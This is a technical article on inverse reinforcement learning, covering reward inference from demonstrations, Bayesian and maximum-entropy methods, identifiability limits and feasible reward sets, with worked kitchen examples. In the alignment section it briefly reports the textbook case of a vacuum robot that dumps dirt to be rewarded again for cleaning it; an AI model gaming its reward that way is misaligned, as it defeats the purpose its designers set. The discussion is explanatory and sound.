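# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations: full demonstrations, separate episodes and reward uncertainty

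## What inverse reinforcement learning does and what it assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what someone wants from what they do. The learner, usually a program inside a robot, receives records of a person carrying out a task. It uses them to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, high for what the person seeks and low for what they avoid. The robot can then use that function to plan, including in places where nobody has shown it what to do.

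IRL is useful when a task is easier to show than to write down. Drivers, for example, trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery without stating a formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that estimated such a formula, with 360 million parameters, from 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved the project's measure of global route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

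### States, actions and rewards

IRL takes its terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act well by trial and error. For example, a robot clearing the breakfast table has to carry a full mug to the sink, and there is a rug in between.

The *state* is everything about the kitchen that matters for the next decision, including where the robot stands, whether it holds the mug, and how full the mug is. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as taking a step or closing its gripper. The *transition model* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. For example, a wet mug might slip from the gripper one time in twenty. The *reward* R(s) is a number for each state. Suppose it is 10 when the mug reaches the sink, −2 for each step that lands on the rug, and 0 elsewhere. The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1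 that reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. These five things make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. One run of a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions, and the *return* of a trajectory is its discounted total reward, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) and so on. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the direct route takes the robot three steps, two onto the rug and one to the sink, for a return of −2(0.9) − 2(0.81) + 10(0.729) = 3.87. The way round the rug takes five steps and returns 10(0.9⁵) = 5.90. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected return, so here it goes round the rug.

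Reinforcement learning works from reward to behaviour, and IRL works in reverse. Someone carries the mug round the rug, and the learner has to find the rug penalty, p. If the learner already knows the kitchen, the discount and the value of reaching the sink, it can work out that the direct route would have returned 7.29 − 1.71p, so going round was the better choice only if p is greater than 0.81. This gives the learner a lower bound on the penalty but not its value, because a penalty of 1 explains the walk as well as a penalty of 50.

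Plain imitation copies the expert's behaviour without inferring a reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses the demonstrations to train a model that predicts an action from a state. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare behaviour cloning with IRL on a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy can learn to turn right at a particular junction, but has little basis for choosing at a junction the expert never visited. IRL could learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies at any junction. Cloning also suffers from covariate shift, in which small errors carry the robot into states that are rare in the training data, where it makes larger errors. But cloning is simpler because it needs no transition model or planner, whereas most IRL algorithms have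 to solve the planning problem again each time they revise their estimate of the reward.

### From Russell's question to apprenticeship learning

Researchers studied versions of this problem before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, trace inverse optimal control, the engineers' version, to Kalman in 1964. Economists developed their own methods for estimating preferences from sequences of choices. Rust was publishing on this in 1987, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have arrived at much the same mathematics. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in machine learning in 1998.

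Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then derived three algorithms. Two of these require the expert's whole policy, meaning what the expert would do in every state, while the third needs only a finite set of trajectories. The main obstacle was what they called degeneracy, the fact that many different reward functions make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward function that separates the expert's policy most sharply from other policies. That function can be computed efficiently, but there is no particular reason to expect people's actual preferences to maximise this separation.

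Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from highway driving. Both could drive competently, but neither was confident he could specify how to weigh a safe following distance against a reasonable speed. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ might record the car's lane or whether it has just hit something. The expected return of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π), the policy's *feature expectations*, is the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If the robot's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, their expected returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length 1 or less, including the true one.

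So the robot can match the expert's performance without identifying the reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies, and repeats until the margin falls below ε. The number of demonstrations their proof requires grows with the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. The guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert performed. Two policies with equal feature expectations in one kitchen can have different feature expectations in another, and the exact weights matter there.

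They tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, few of which carried a reward. The IRL learner needed only a few trajectories to approach the expert's performance. A learner that copied the expert's action in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. The comparison somewhat favored the IRL learner, since it had the transition model and the block layout in advance and the copier used neither.

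In a second experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style. It learned a negative weight on collisions for careful driving (−0.077) and a positive one for the demolition style (0.234). These signs make sense, although the theory guarantees nothing about individual weights. The styles had no known true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could not score the learned drivers by their return. Instead, they judged the resemblance by eye and compared feature expectations. For careful driving, the right-lane feature expectation was 0.598 in the demonstration and 0.604 in the learned policy. The match was looser for the demolition style, where the middle-lane values were 0.467 in the demonstration and 0.320 in the learned policy.

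### Why alignment researchers took it up, and the coffee problem

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want. Much of the difficulty is in stating the objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. IRL seems to avoid this problem because nobody has to write the objective.

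Steinhardt and Evans name Russell as the most notable advocate of using IRL to learn human values. They find the approach promising partly because any record of human behaviour could supply data. They worry that a learner can predict behaviour well and still have the values wrong, because nobody observes the values directly. For example, someone might spend 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model on which this person simply enjoys boring tasks would predict 99% of the days correctly.

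Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised what has become the standard objection to inferring a human's reward function and giving it to a machine as its own. Suppose a robot uses IRL to learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee. If it adopts their reward function, it will want coffee itself, when the human wanted it to make the coffee.

This is easy to fix by specifying whose reward the robot maximises. The robot's objective is always to maximise reward for the human, and it uses demonstrations to learn what that reward is. If it learns that coffee is good, it plans to put coffee in the human's cup. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalise this as a cooperative game, now often called an assistance game, in which human and robot share the human's reward function but only the human knows it. The objection has little force against apprenticeship learning of the 2004 kind, where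 the robot takes over the driving, the features describe lanes and collisions, and the robot is meant to want what the driver wanted. It applies where the reward concerns the person's own body or experience, as much of what people care about does.

Developers of large language models later adopted a cruder method related to IRL, in which they train a reward model on people's judgements of a system's outputs and then optimise the system against that model. Learning from demonstrations is still widely used in robotics.

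### The standard pipeline and what it takes for granted

Applying IRL usually takes four steps: collecting demonstrations, inferring a reward, planning with it, and deploying the robot. Each step introduces an assumption.

**Collecting demonstrations.** A person performs the task, typically several times, and a system records it. Osa and colleagues mention recording by motion capture, which tracks the person's own body, and by teleoperation, in which the person controls the robot's body remotely. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the data must consist of states and actions, which is a reasonable requirement for a driver parking a car but an unrealistic one for a YouTube video. The method also assumes complete trajectories, recorded from the beginning of the task to the end, that together pass through the states that matter.

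Abbeel and Ng cut off their recordings only once discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible. With γ at 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, that happens after about 44 steps. A recording that stops halfway to the sink can leave out steps that still matter. If no demonstration takes the mug past an open laptop, the data contain no evidence about laptops, and any reward the learner assigns to passing one is a guess.

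The program now looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour. It needs the transition model to work out what else the person could have done. It also needs a rule connecting what the person wants to what they do, so it assumes the person is an expert. In the strict version of this assumption, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call *demonstration by expert*, the person maximises return as if no robot were there. A softer and more common version assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better choices are more likely but not certain.

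Both versions assume something about the person's purpose as well as their skill, because they rule out someone who takes a detour to teach the robot something. They also assume that the person has full knowledge of the situation. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, someone walks to a café without knowing that it has already closed, and a learner that makes this assumption may conclude that they wanted a walk.

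**Planning.** Usually more than one reward function fits the demonstrations, as with the rug penalty, but the standard pipeline passes only one estimate to the planner. Max-margin methods, for example, use their margin rule to pick one of the functions that fit, and the planner then uses it as if it were the true reward. This does no harm in the original kitchen, because every penalty above 0.81 leads to the same route.

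In another kitchen, the way round the rug takes ten steps and has a return of 3.49. The direct route across the rug is better if the penalty is 1, with a return of 5.58, but much worse if the penalty is 5, with a return of −1.26. The demonstration fits both penalties equally well, so a robot that kept only the penalty of 1 will carry the full mug across the rug without any sign that the penalty was uncertain.

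**Deployment.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe apprenticeship learning as a game with a learning phase, in which the robot gathers information about the reward, and a deployment phase, in which it acts without supervision. This assumes that learning ends before deployment begins. One practical advantage is that an engineer can inspect the finished policy before anyone relies on it, as Abbeel and Ng did when they picked each driving policy by looking at the candidates. But if someone takes the mug out of the gripper in the second week to stop the robot crossing the rug, the robot still plans with the same reward the next morning.

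## Inferring a reward from complete demonstrations

Suppose the kitchen has only two routes to the sink. The direct route takes 3 steps and crosses the rug, while the detour takes 5 steps and avoids it. Each step gives a reward of −1, and crossing the rug gives an additional −w. Without discounting, the direct route has a return of −3 − w and the detour has a return of −5. The person carries the mug along the detour from start to finish, and the learner has to infer w. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the learner considers only the values 0, 1 and 5, each with prior probability one third.

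If the person always takes the better route, the detour rules out every w below 2, and only 5 is left. Max-margin selection also picks 5, because that value puts the detour furthest ahead of the direct route. Both methods have trouble if the same person walks straight across the rug the next day, because that choice rules out every w above 2 and leaves no candidate that fits both days.

### From a route to a posterior

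A learner can cope with the second day if it assumes that people usually take the better route and sometimes take the worse one. The Boltzmann-rational model puts this into a formula:

P(route | w) = exp(β × return of that route) / Σ exp(β × return of each possible route)

The sum in the denominator runs over every route the person could have taken. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better routes. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best route. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a demonstration as a choice from an implicit set, meaning that the learner treats the person as having picked from a list of routes that nobody showed them.

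With β = 1 and w = 0, the probability of the detour is e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³), or about 0.12. The same calculation gives the probabilities for the other two values of w. Bayes' rule then multiplies each probability by the prior, one third, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Rug cost w | Return of direct route | Return of detour | Probability of the detour | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −5 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
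| 1 | −4 | −5 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −8 | −5 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The posterior mean of w is 3.75. The learner favours w = 5 but gives 29% probability to values under which the detour was a mistake. If it assumed a more reliable person, with β = 2, the posterior would be 0.02, 0.10 and 0.88, and as β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to w = 5. A crossing on the second day no longer causes a contradiction, and with β = 1 it changes the posterior to 0.30, 0.57 and 0.13.

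All of this evidence comes from the denominator. The detour returns −5 whatever w is, so the numerator is the same for all three candidates, which differ only in how attractive they make the direct route. The sum has to cover complete routes because the detour is informative only if its two extra steps are included, and that requires counting both routes all the way to the sink. The sum also has to include only the routes that were available at the time. If a closed door had blocked the direct route, the detour would have had probability 1 under every w, and the posterior would have stayed at one third each.

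### Bayesian IRL

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this reasoning to Markov decision processes in general. They scored one action at a time instead of a whole route, using the optimal Q-function. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. With the denominator written out, their model is:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)), summing over every action a′ available in s

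P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × the product of P(a | s, R) over every recorded state and action

Multiplying the probabilities assumes the person follows one fixed policy throughout. The model also assumes they are trying to earn reward, not experimenting. In the two-route kitchen, the person has one real choice, at the fork, so this model gives the same posterior as the table.

Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior absorbs the denominators into a single constant, which is a mistake when the denominators depend on the reward, as they do here. Every Q-value along the detour is the same for all three values of w, so without the denominators the learner would learn nothing from the demonstration. Later papers write out the sum in the denominators.

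The prior P(R) encodes outside knowledge about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner with no such knowledge, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero for tasks where most states do not matter. For a task with a goal, they suggest a prior with peaks at the low and high ends. They also designed a prior for simulated dungeon games that links the rewards of neighbouring states.

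Ramachandran and Amir proved that one of Ng and Russell's algorithms is a special case. If the expert's policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it, the algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior and discards the rest of the posterior. They preferred the posterior mean, because posteriors in IRL often have several peaks. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy that does best on average over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward. In the kitchen, a mean w of 3.75 gives the direct route a return of −6.75, and the robot takes the detour. But the mean doesn't reflect the robot's uncertainty, since it would be the same if the robot were certain that w is 3.75.

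To test the method, Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two imperfect experts. One was a reinforcement learner that they stopped before it had fully learned the task, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's did, and the resulting policies lost less return. The test shows that the method tolerates some kinds of error, but it provides little evidence about human error because the experts were programs.

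### Maximum-entropy IRL

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) builds on Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching feature expectations. Many different mixtures of routes have the same average features, and Abbeel and Ng gave no reason to prefer one. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the matching allows and so adds no preferences beyond what is needed to match the data.

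For an environment without randomness, this requirement leads to a single formula for the probability of a path ζ:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ′)) over all paths ζ′

Here f(ζ) is the sum of the features along the path, and θ is the vector of reward weights. In the kitchen, the features are the number of steps and whether the path crosses the rug. Their weights are −1 and −w, so we get the Boltzmann formula again with β = 1.

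The learner chooses θ to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. In each round, it compares the average features of the person's paths with the averages its current weights predict, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. If a person takes the detour on 73 trips out of 100, the fit settles at w = 3, where the model also predicts 73%. If they take it every time, w grows without limit, because the predicted share never reaches 100%. A prior or a penalty on large weights prevents this.

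A large network has too many paths to add up one by one, because their number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the destination, recursively computing each state's share of Z from the shares of its neighbours. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state.

Normalising over whole paths and normalising over single actions can give different answers. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share a first road before they split. The action-by-action model gives the third route 50% and the two that share a road 25% each, and the figures change for the journey back. The path model gives each route a third in both directions. In the action-by-action model, the best policy may not be the most probable one.

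The difference also affects the inferred reward. Suppose the kitchen detour can pass on either side of the table, in 5 steps each way, and the person goes left. The action-by-action posterior stays at 0.09, 0.20 and 0.71. The path posterior becomes 0.13, 0.26 and 0.61, because a person is more likely to take a detour by chance when two are available. This change is reasonable if the two sides of the table are separate options, but misleading if the person thinks of them as one.

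Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They fitted each model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. The route the path model predicted shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model, 75.3% for a max-margin model and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. These gaps are small, but the path model had a larger advantage in the probability it assigned to the drivers' routes, which was nearly three times that of the action-by-action model on a typical trip. To save time, they summed only over a fixed class of reasonably good paths, so the largest test of the idea at that date did not use the full sum.

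The formula needs a change when actions have random outcomes, because the person chooses the actions and chance does the rest. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 version multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its transitions, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Later work uses *maximum causal entropy*. It has the same form as the action-by-action model but replaces Q* with a "soft" Q-function, which allows for imperfect choices later on as well as now:

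Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + (γ/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s′, a′))]

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who chooses a direct train over a slightly faster journey with several connections, because missing one would cause serious problems.

Economists use nearly the same formula but explain it differently. Rawat and Rust describe models in which the traveller makes no mistakes, and their choices look random because the observer does not see everything they see. In these models, β measures how much the observer cannot see.

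### What unlimited data cannot settle

Suppose the learner watches the person walk to the sink every day for years. If it knows β, it can infer w from the share of detours, since the model predicts 73% at w = 3 and 95% at w = 5. A person who never made mistakes would take the detour every time in both cases, so the learner could not tell the two values apart. Occasional mistakes therefore help identify w, but only if they follow the Boltzmann formula.

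Even an ideal record leaves some things undetermined, including the *scale* of the reward. If every cost doubles and β halves, all the probabilities stay the same, so a learner that does not know β cannot tell a person with strong preferences from a careful one. The kitchen example fixed the scale in advance by setting both the cost of a step and β to 1. Scaling rarely matters for planning, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best.

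The next ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, with 0 for states where the task ends. Then define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Along a complete route these amounts cancel, apart from −Φ at the starting state, which every route shares. For example, let Φ equal w on the rug and 0 elsewhere. If the original reward has a penalty of w for stepping onto the rug, the new reward moves that penalty to stepping off. The direct route still returns −3 − w, so we can't tell from the person's routes which of the two steps they dislike.

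Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add an ambiguity called *S′-redistribution*, which arises when the reward depends on the outcome of an action. Suppose a wet mug slips one time in twenty. A person who values a safe carry at −1 and a slip at −21 averages −2 per carry. Someone who values both at −2 has the same average, so the two behave identically at this slip rate.

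Skalse and colleagues proved that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy with a known β, a learner that knows the whole policy can determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The remaining rewards all rank every policy in the same order, so the robot can use any of them in the original environment. The ambiguity is much larger with an optimal demonstrator, where the learner can only narrow the reward down to the feasible reward set. If the learner knows every optimal action in every state, the remaining rewards agree on the best policies but can rank the others differently, which matters if the robot cannot find or carry out a best policy and must choose among the others.

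For a Bayesian learner, these results mean that observations never completely remove the influence of the prior. If two rewards predict the same behaviour, every observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the learner initially assigns twice as much probability to the person disliking stepping onto the rug as to their disliking stepping off it, that ratio will be the same after ten years of observations.

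### Taking the reward to another environment

The ambiguities cause trouble when the robot uses the inferred reward in a different environment. In the kitchen where the mug slips one time in twenty, the two people with wet mugs are indistinguishable. In a kitchen where it slips half the time, one of them averages −11 per carry and the other still averages −2. A robot that inferred the second person's reward from the first person's demonstrations would carry wet mugs far too readily.

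Skalse and Abate proved that this is a general problem. If S′-redistribution does not change the behaviour that a model predicts, which is true of all the standard behavioural models, then any difference in transition probabilities, even in one state, removes the guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policies. On their measure of distance between rewards, which runs from 0 to 1, two rewards that fit the data can be at distance 1 in the new environment. In their example, two reward functions both favour going right on a grid with slippery floors, where a move may drift diagonally. On a dry grid, one favours right and the other favours left.

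Changing the discount factor has the same effect through potential shaping. In another example, the robot can go from a start to a goal directly or through a middle state. Adding 90 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it doesn't change the value of that route at a discount of 0.9, because the later 100 is worth 90. At a discount of 0.8 the 100 is worth 80, so the route's value rises by 10. Larger numbers can reverse any preference between the two routes.

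These worst-case results show that some reward fitting the data would be badly wrong elsewhere, but a learner need not choose that reward. The smaller the change in discount, the larger the cancelling numbers must be to reverse a preference, and a prior that favours small or simple rewards gives little weight to rewards with such large numbers. Skalse and Abate accept that assuming simplicity can help if the true reward is likely to be simple. They also note that S′-redistribution disappears if rewards depend only on the state and action. That helps only if the person's real reward has this form, and a form of the potential-shaping ambiguity that depends on the environment's transition probabilities still remains.

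Demonstrations from several environments can remove much of the ambiguity. If the learner sees how the person handles wet mugs in both kitchens, it has two averages, −2 and −11, and two unknowns, so it can solve for −1 and −21. A second environment also helps with the rug when the person is perfectly optimal. The detour gives only a lower bound on w, but if the person crosses the rug in a kitchen where the detour takes 6 extra steps, w is at most 6.

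*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which demonstrations from two experts with the same reward, acting in sufficiently different environments, identify that reward up to an added constant. One expert is also enough if the environment changes over time and the expert adapts to it. A limited number of demonstrations can't be expected to give an exact answer, so *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses *ε-transferability*. A reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if the same error margin, ε, holds in all of them.

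An engineer still has to choose the environments, and each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments. A laboratory might change an object's friction or weight between demonstrations, which takes little effort compared with demonstrating the task. For each available environment, the method estimates how much a small change in each part of the reward would change the expert's behaviour there. If the behaviour would not change at all, no number of demonstrations there can reveal that part. The learner first goes through the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations wherever it expects to learn most relative to what it already knows.

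Villin and colleagues proved that the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed to learn an equally transferable reward. The main guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is. If the expert departs from the assumed model, this adds an error proportional to the departure. In an environment outside the available set, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects.

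### Computing the posterior

A learner can compute the posterior by hand when there are three candidate values, but has to approximate it when each of a thousand states has its own unknown reward. Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of reward functions that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, changes the reward slightly at each step, checks whether the current policy is still optimal, and updates it if not. They proved that in the special case of a uniform prior and small rewards, the number of steps needed grows with the square of the number of states. But each step may also require some planning, which takes a lot of computation in large environments.

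Newer methods avoid most of that planning by working in the other direction. Getting from a reward to its optimal Q-function means solving the whole planning problem, but getting back takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar et al., 2024) presents ValueWalk, which does a random walk over Q-functions and converts them to rewards. For example, if the best return from the fork by way of the detour is −5, and the best return from the next square is −4, then the reward for the step between them is −1. ValueWalk can handle larger problems than PolicyWalk and was the first sampling method of this kind to handle continuous states.

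Sampling is still slow in high dimensions. The alternative is variational inference, which takes a simple family of distributions and adjusts the parameters until the resulting distribution resembles the posterior. Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar applied this to IRL in 2021 with a method called AVRIL. AVRIL is overconfident because it keeps a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the Q-function.

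*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) keeps a distribution over Q-functions instead. A neural network gives each state and action a mean and a standard deviation for its Q-value. It also estimates how the errors are correlated, because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state does not change the person's choices. The method, QVIRL, then derives the distribution over rewards from the one-line equation, using approximations for the maximum and for the Boltzmann formula. The training objective favours distributions that make the demonstrations probable and penalises moving away from the prior.

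The first test used 100 random 8 by 8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. Bajgar and colleagues treated ValueWalk's samples as the correct posterior. They checked how often the true reward of a square fell inside each method's 90% interval, which should happen about 90% of the time. The rate was 90.1% for QVIRL, 88.8% for ValueWalk and 52.1% for AVRIL. They also scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal. ValueWalk scored 75.4, QVIRL 70.8 and AVRIL −22.2. QVIRL was further behind ValueWalk in the worst tenth of cases, at 49.0 against 59.9, so it is less reliable about unlikely but bad outcomes than about averages.

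QVIRL also runs on problems too large for sampling. In a simulated moon landing and a highway-driving simulator, it reached expert-like performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, although they caught up when given more. On two Atari games, it learned from raw screen images and 20 demonstrations. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, while IQ-Learn, a strong method that produces no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740. The posterior did not improve play on these games, but it was more useful for predicting the expert's moves in games the methods had not seen, where QVIRL did much better than IQ-Learn, and for choosing which demonstration to request next. On the moon landing, requesting demonstrations where the posterior was uncertain worked much better than requesting them at random.

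The Atari experts were programs that Bajgar and colleagues built to follow the same Boltzmann model QVIRL assumes, so the Atari results show that the computation works but do not test the model of human behaviour. There is also still a large gap in scale between QVIRL and the IRL systems in real use. Bajgar and colleagues note that those systems, including the one for Google Maps, generally learn a single reward rather than a posterior.

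The demonstrations in the grid experiments also left much of the reward uncertain. Five demonstrations of five steps visit at most 25 of the 64 squares, and elsewhere the learner often cannot rule out a negative reward. Bajgar and colleagues used ValueWalk's posterior to score two policies. The policy that was optimal under the true reward scored 64, while the policy planned from the posterior mean scored 112, because the optimal policy did not avoid squares whose reward the learner was unsure about.

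## Situations the demonstrations never reach

The person in the kitchen demonstrates carrying a mug around the rug. Later, the robot has to carry a mug down a hall where the short route brushes past a vase. Let v be the penalty for brushing past the vase, and suppose the learner started by giving v = 0 and v = 5 a probability of one half each. No route through the kitchen passes a vase, so both values predict the same behaviour there, and the probabilities stay at one half each however many times the person demonstrates.

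The robot still has to choose a way down the hall. If the short way takes 3 steps and the long way 5, with a reward of −1 per step, the average v of 2.5 gives the short way a return of −5.5 and the long way −5, so the robot takes the long way. If the engineer had started with 70% on v = 0, the average would be 1.5, the short way would return −4.5, and the robot would go past the vase. It would also take the short way with one of Ramachandran and Amir's priors centred on zero. The prior therefore determines the route, though whoever chose it may not have considered vases.

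*Coverage* means the set of states and actions that the available data visit with positive probability. The learner can still have evidence about a state outside the data. The person never stepped on the rug, but the detour was evidence about the rug because the learner knew the person could have crossed it. The detour gave no such evidence about the vase, which was not on any route the person could have taken. Most of the theory about coverage deals with a case in between, where the person passed up an option and the learner does not know where it led.

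### Two definitions of the feasible reward set

Theorists who don't want to rely on a prior can ask for the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 that IRL should compute this whole set and leave the choice of a single reward for later. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, compare the 2021 definition with a new one. Both assume a task with a fixed number of steps, H, and an expert who always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. Write Q^E(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert, and J(π) for the expected return of a policy π from the start of the task. A reward belongs to the set if:

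- **2021:** Q^E(s, the expert's action) ≥ Q^E(s, a) for every state s, every action a and every step
- **2024:** J(the expert's policy) equals the highest J that any policy can reach

The 2021 definition requires the expert to be optimal everywhere, including in places the expert never goes. Suppose the person would walk on to the sink if they were ever at the edge of the rug. Now take a rug penalty so high that turning back would be better from there. The 2021 definition excludes this penalty because it makes the person's behaviour on the rug a mistake. The 2024 definition includes it because the detour is still the best route from the door, and that route never touches the rug. The set of rewards under the 2021 definition is therefore always contained in the 2024 set, and the two are equal if the expert visits every state at every step.

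To check the 2021 definition, a learner has to know what the expert would do in every state. A learner that can question the expert can find this out, but an *offline* learner, which gets only a fixed batch of recordings, would need recordings that cover every state. To check the 2024 definition, it needs the expert's actions only in the states the expert visits.

Lazzati and colleagues defend the change by pointing out that a robot trained on any reward in the newer set will act as the expert does in every state the expert visits, and so will never reach the states where it might act differently. This is true as long as the robot starts where the expert started and its actions have the same effects. If someone moves the robot onto the rug, it is in a state where the accepted rewards disagree about what to do next. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse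 Reinforcement Learning* gives a sufficient condition for a reward learned from one expert to transfer despite small changes in the effects of actions.

### Why the newer set is still out of reach

The methods in the previous section assumed that the learner knows the transition model, but an offline learner usually has to estimate it from the recordings. To check whether the expert's return is the highest possible, the learner needs to know the return of every other policy, which depends on where actions that nobody took would lead.

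Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility*, with a very small example, that no amount of data solves this. In a household version of the example, a person starts in a hallway and takes one step, either through an open arch to the kitchen or through a closed door. Every recording shows the person going through the arch. Suppose the reward is 1 for being in the hallway, 1 for the pantry and 0 for the kitchen. If the door leads to the pantry, the person could have had 2 but got 1, so this reward cannot explain their choice. If the door, like the arch, leads to the kitchen, the person lost nothing and the reward fits. The recordings are the same in both houses, so no algorithm can tell from them whether the reward belongs to the feasible set.

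The 2024 paper computes two sets that the data can determine. The learner considers every transition model that agrees with the recordings wherever the recordings reach. The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under all of these models, and the *super-feasible set* contains the rewards that do so under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them. The pantry reward is in the super-feasible set but not the sub-feasible set. A reward of 1 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere is in both, because the person's behavior is optimal wherever the door leads. Neither set contains a reward that gives 10 for turning the door handle and between 0 and 1 for anything else, because the person would have lost at least 8 by not touching the handle.

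Lazzati and colleagues proved that these are the tightest inner and outer sets that anyone can learn from the data. They also give the learner a second batch of recordings, from someone who explores more widely. The learner uses this batch only to learn where actions lead, because the explorer's choices are no evidence about what the expert wants. The 2024 results assume that the explorer sometimes takes the expert's actions in the states the expert visits. If the second batch covers every state and action, the inner and outer sets both equal the feasible set.

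### Pessimism about the reward set

The two sets described so far assume unlimited recordings of the places the data reach. With a limited number, the learner's estimates of the transition probabilities are slightly wrong, and so are the sets it computes from them. For example, a reward may be wrongly included in the inner set because a mug happened not to slip in any of the twelve recorded carries.

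In offline reinforcement learning, *pessimism* means assigning low values to actions that rarely appear in the data. Lazzati and colleagues apply the idea to sets of rewards in an algorithm called PIRLO, which puts a margin of error around each estimated transition probability. Its inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model within those margins, and its outer set contains the rewards that do so under at least one. The true feasible set then lies between the two with a probability the user can set, such as 95%.

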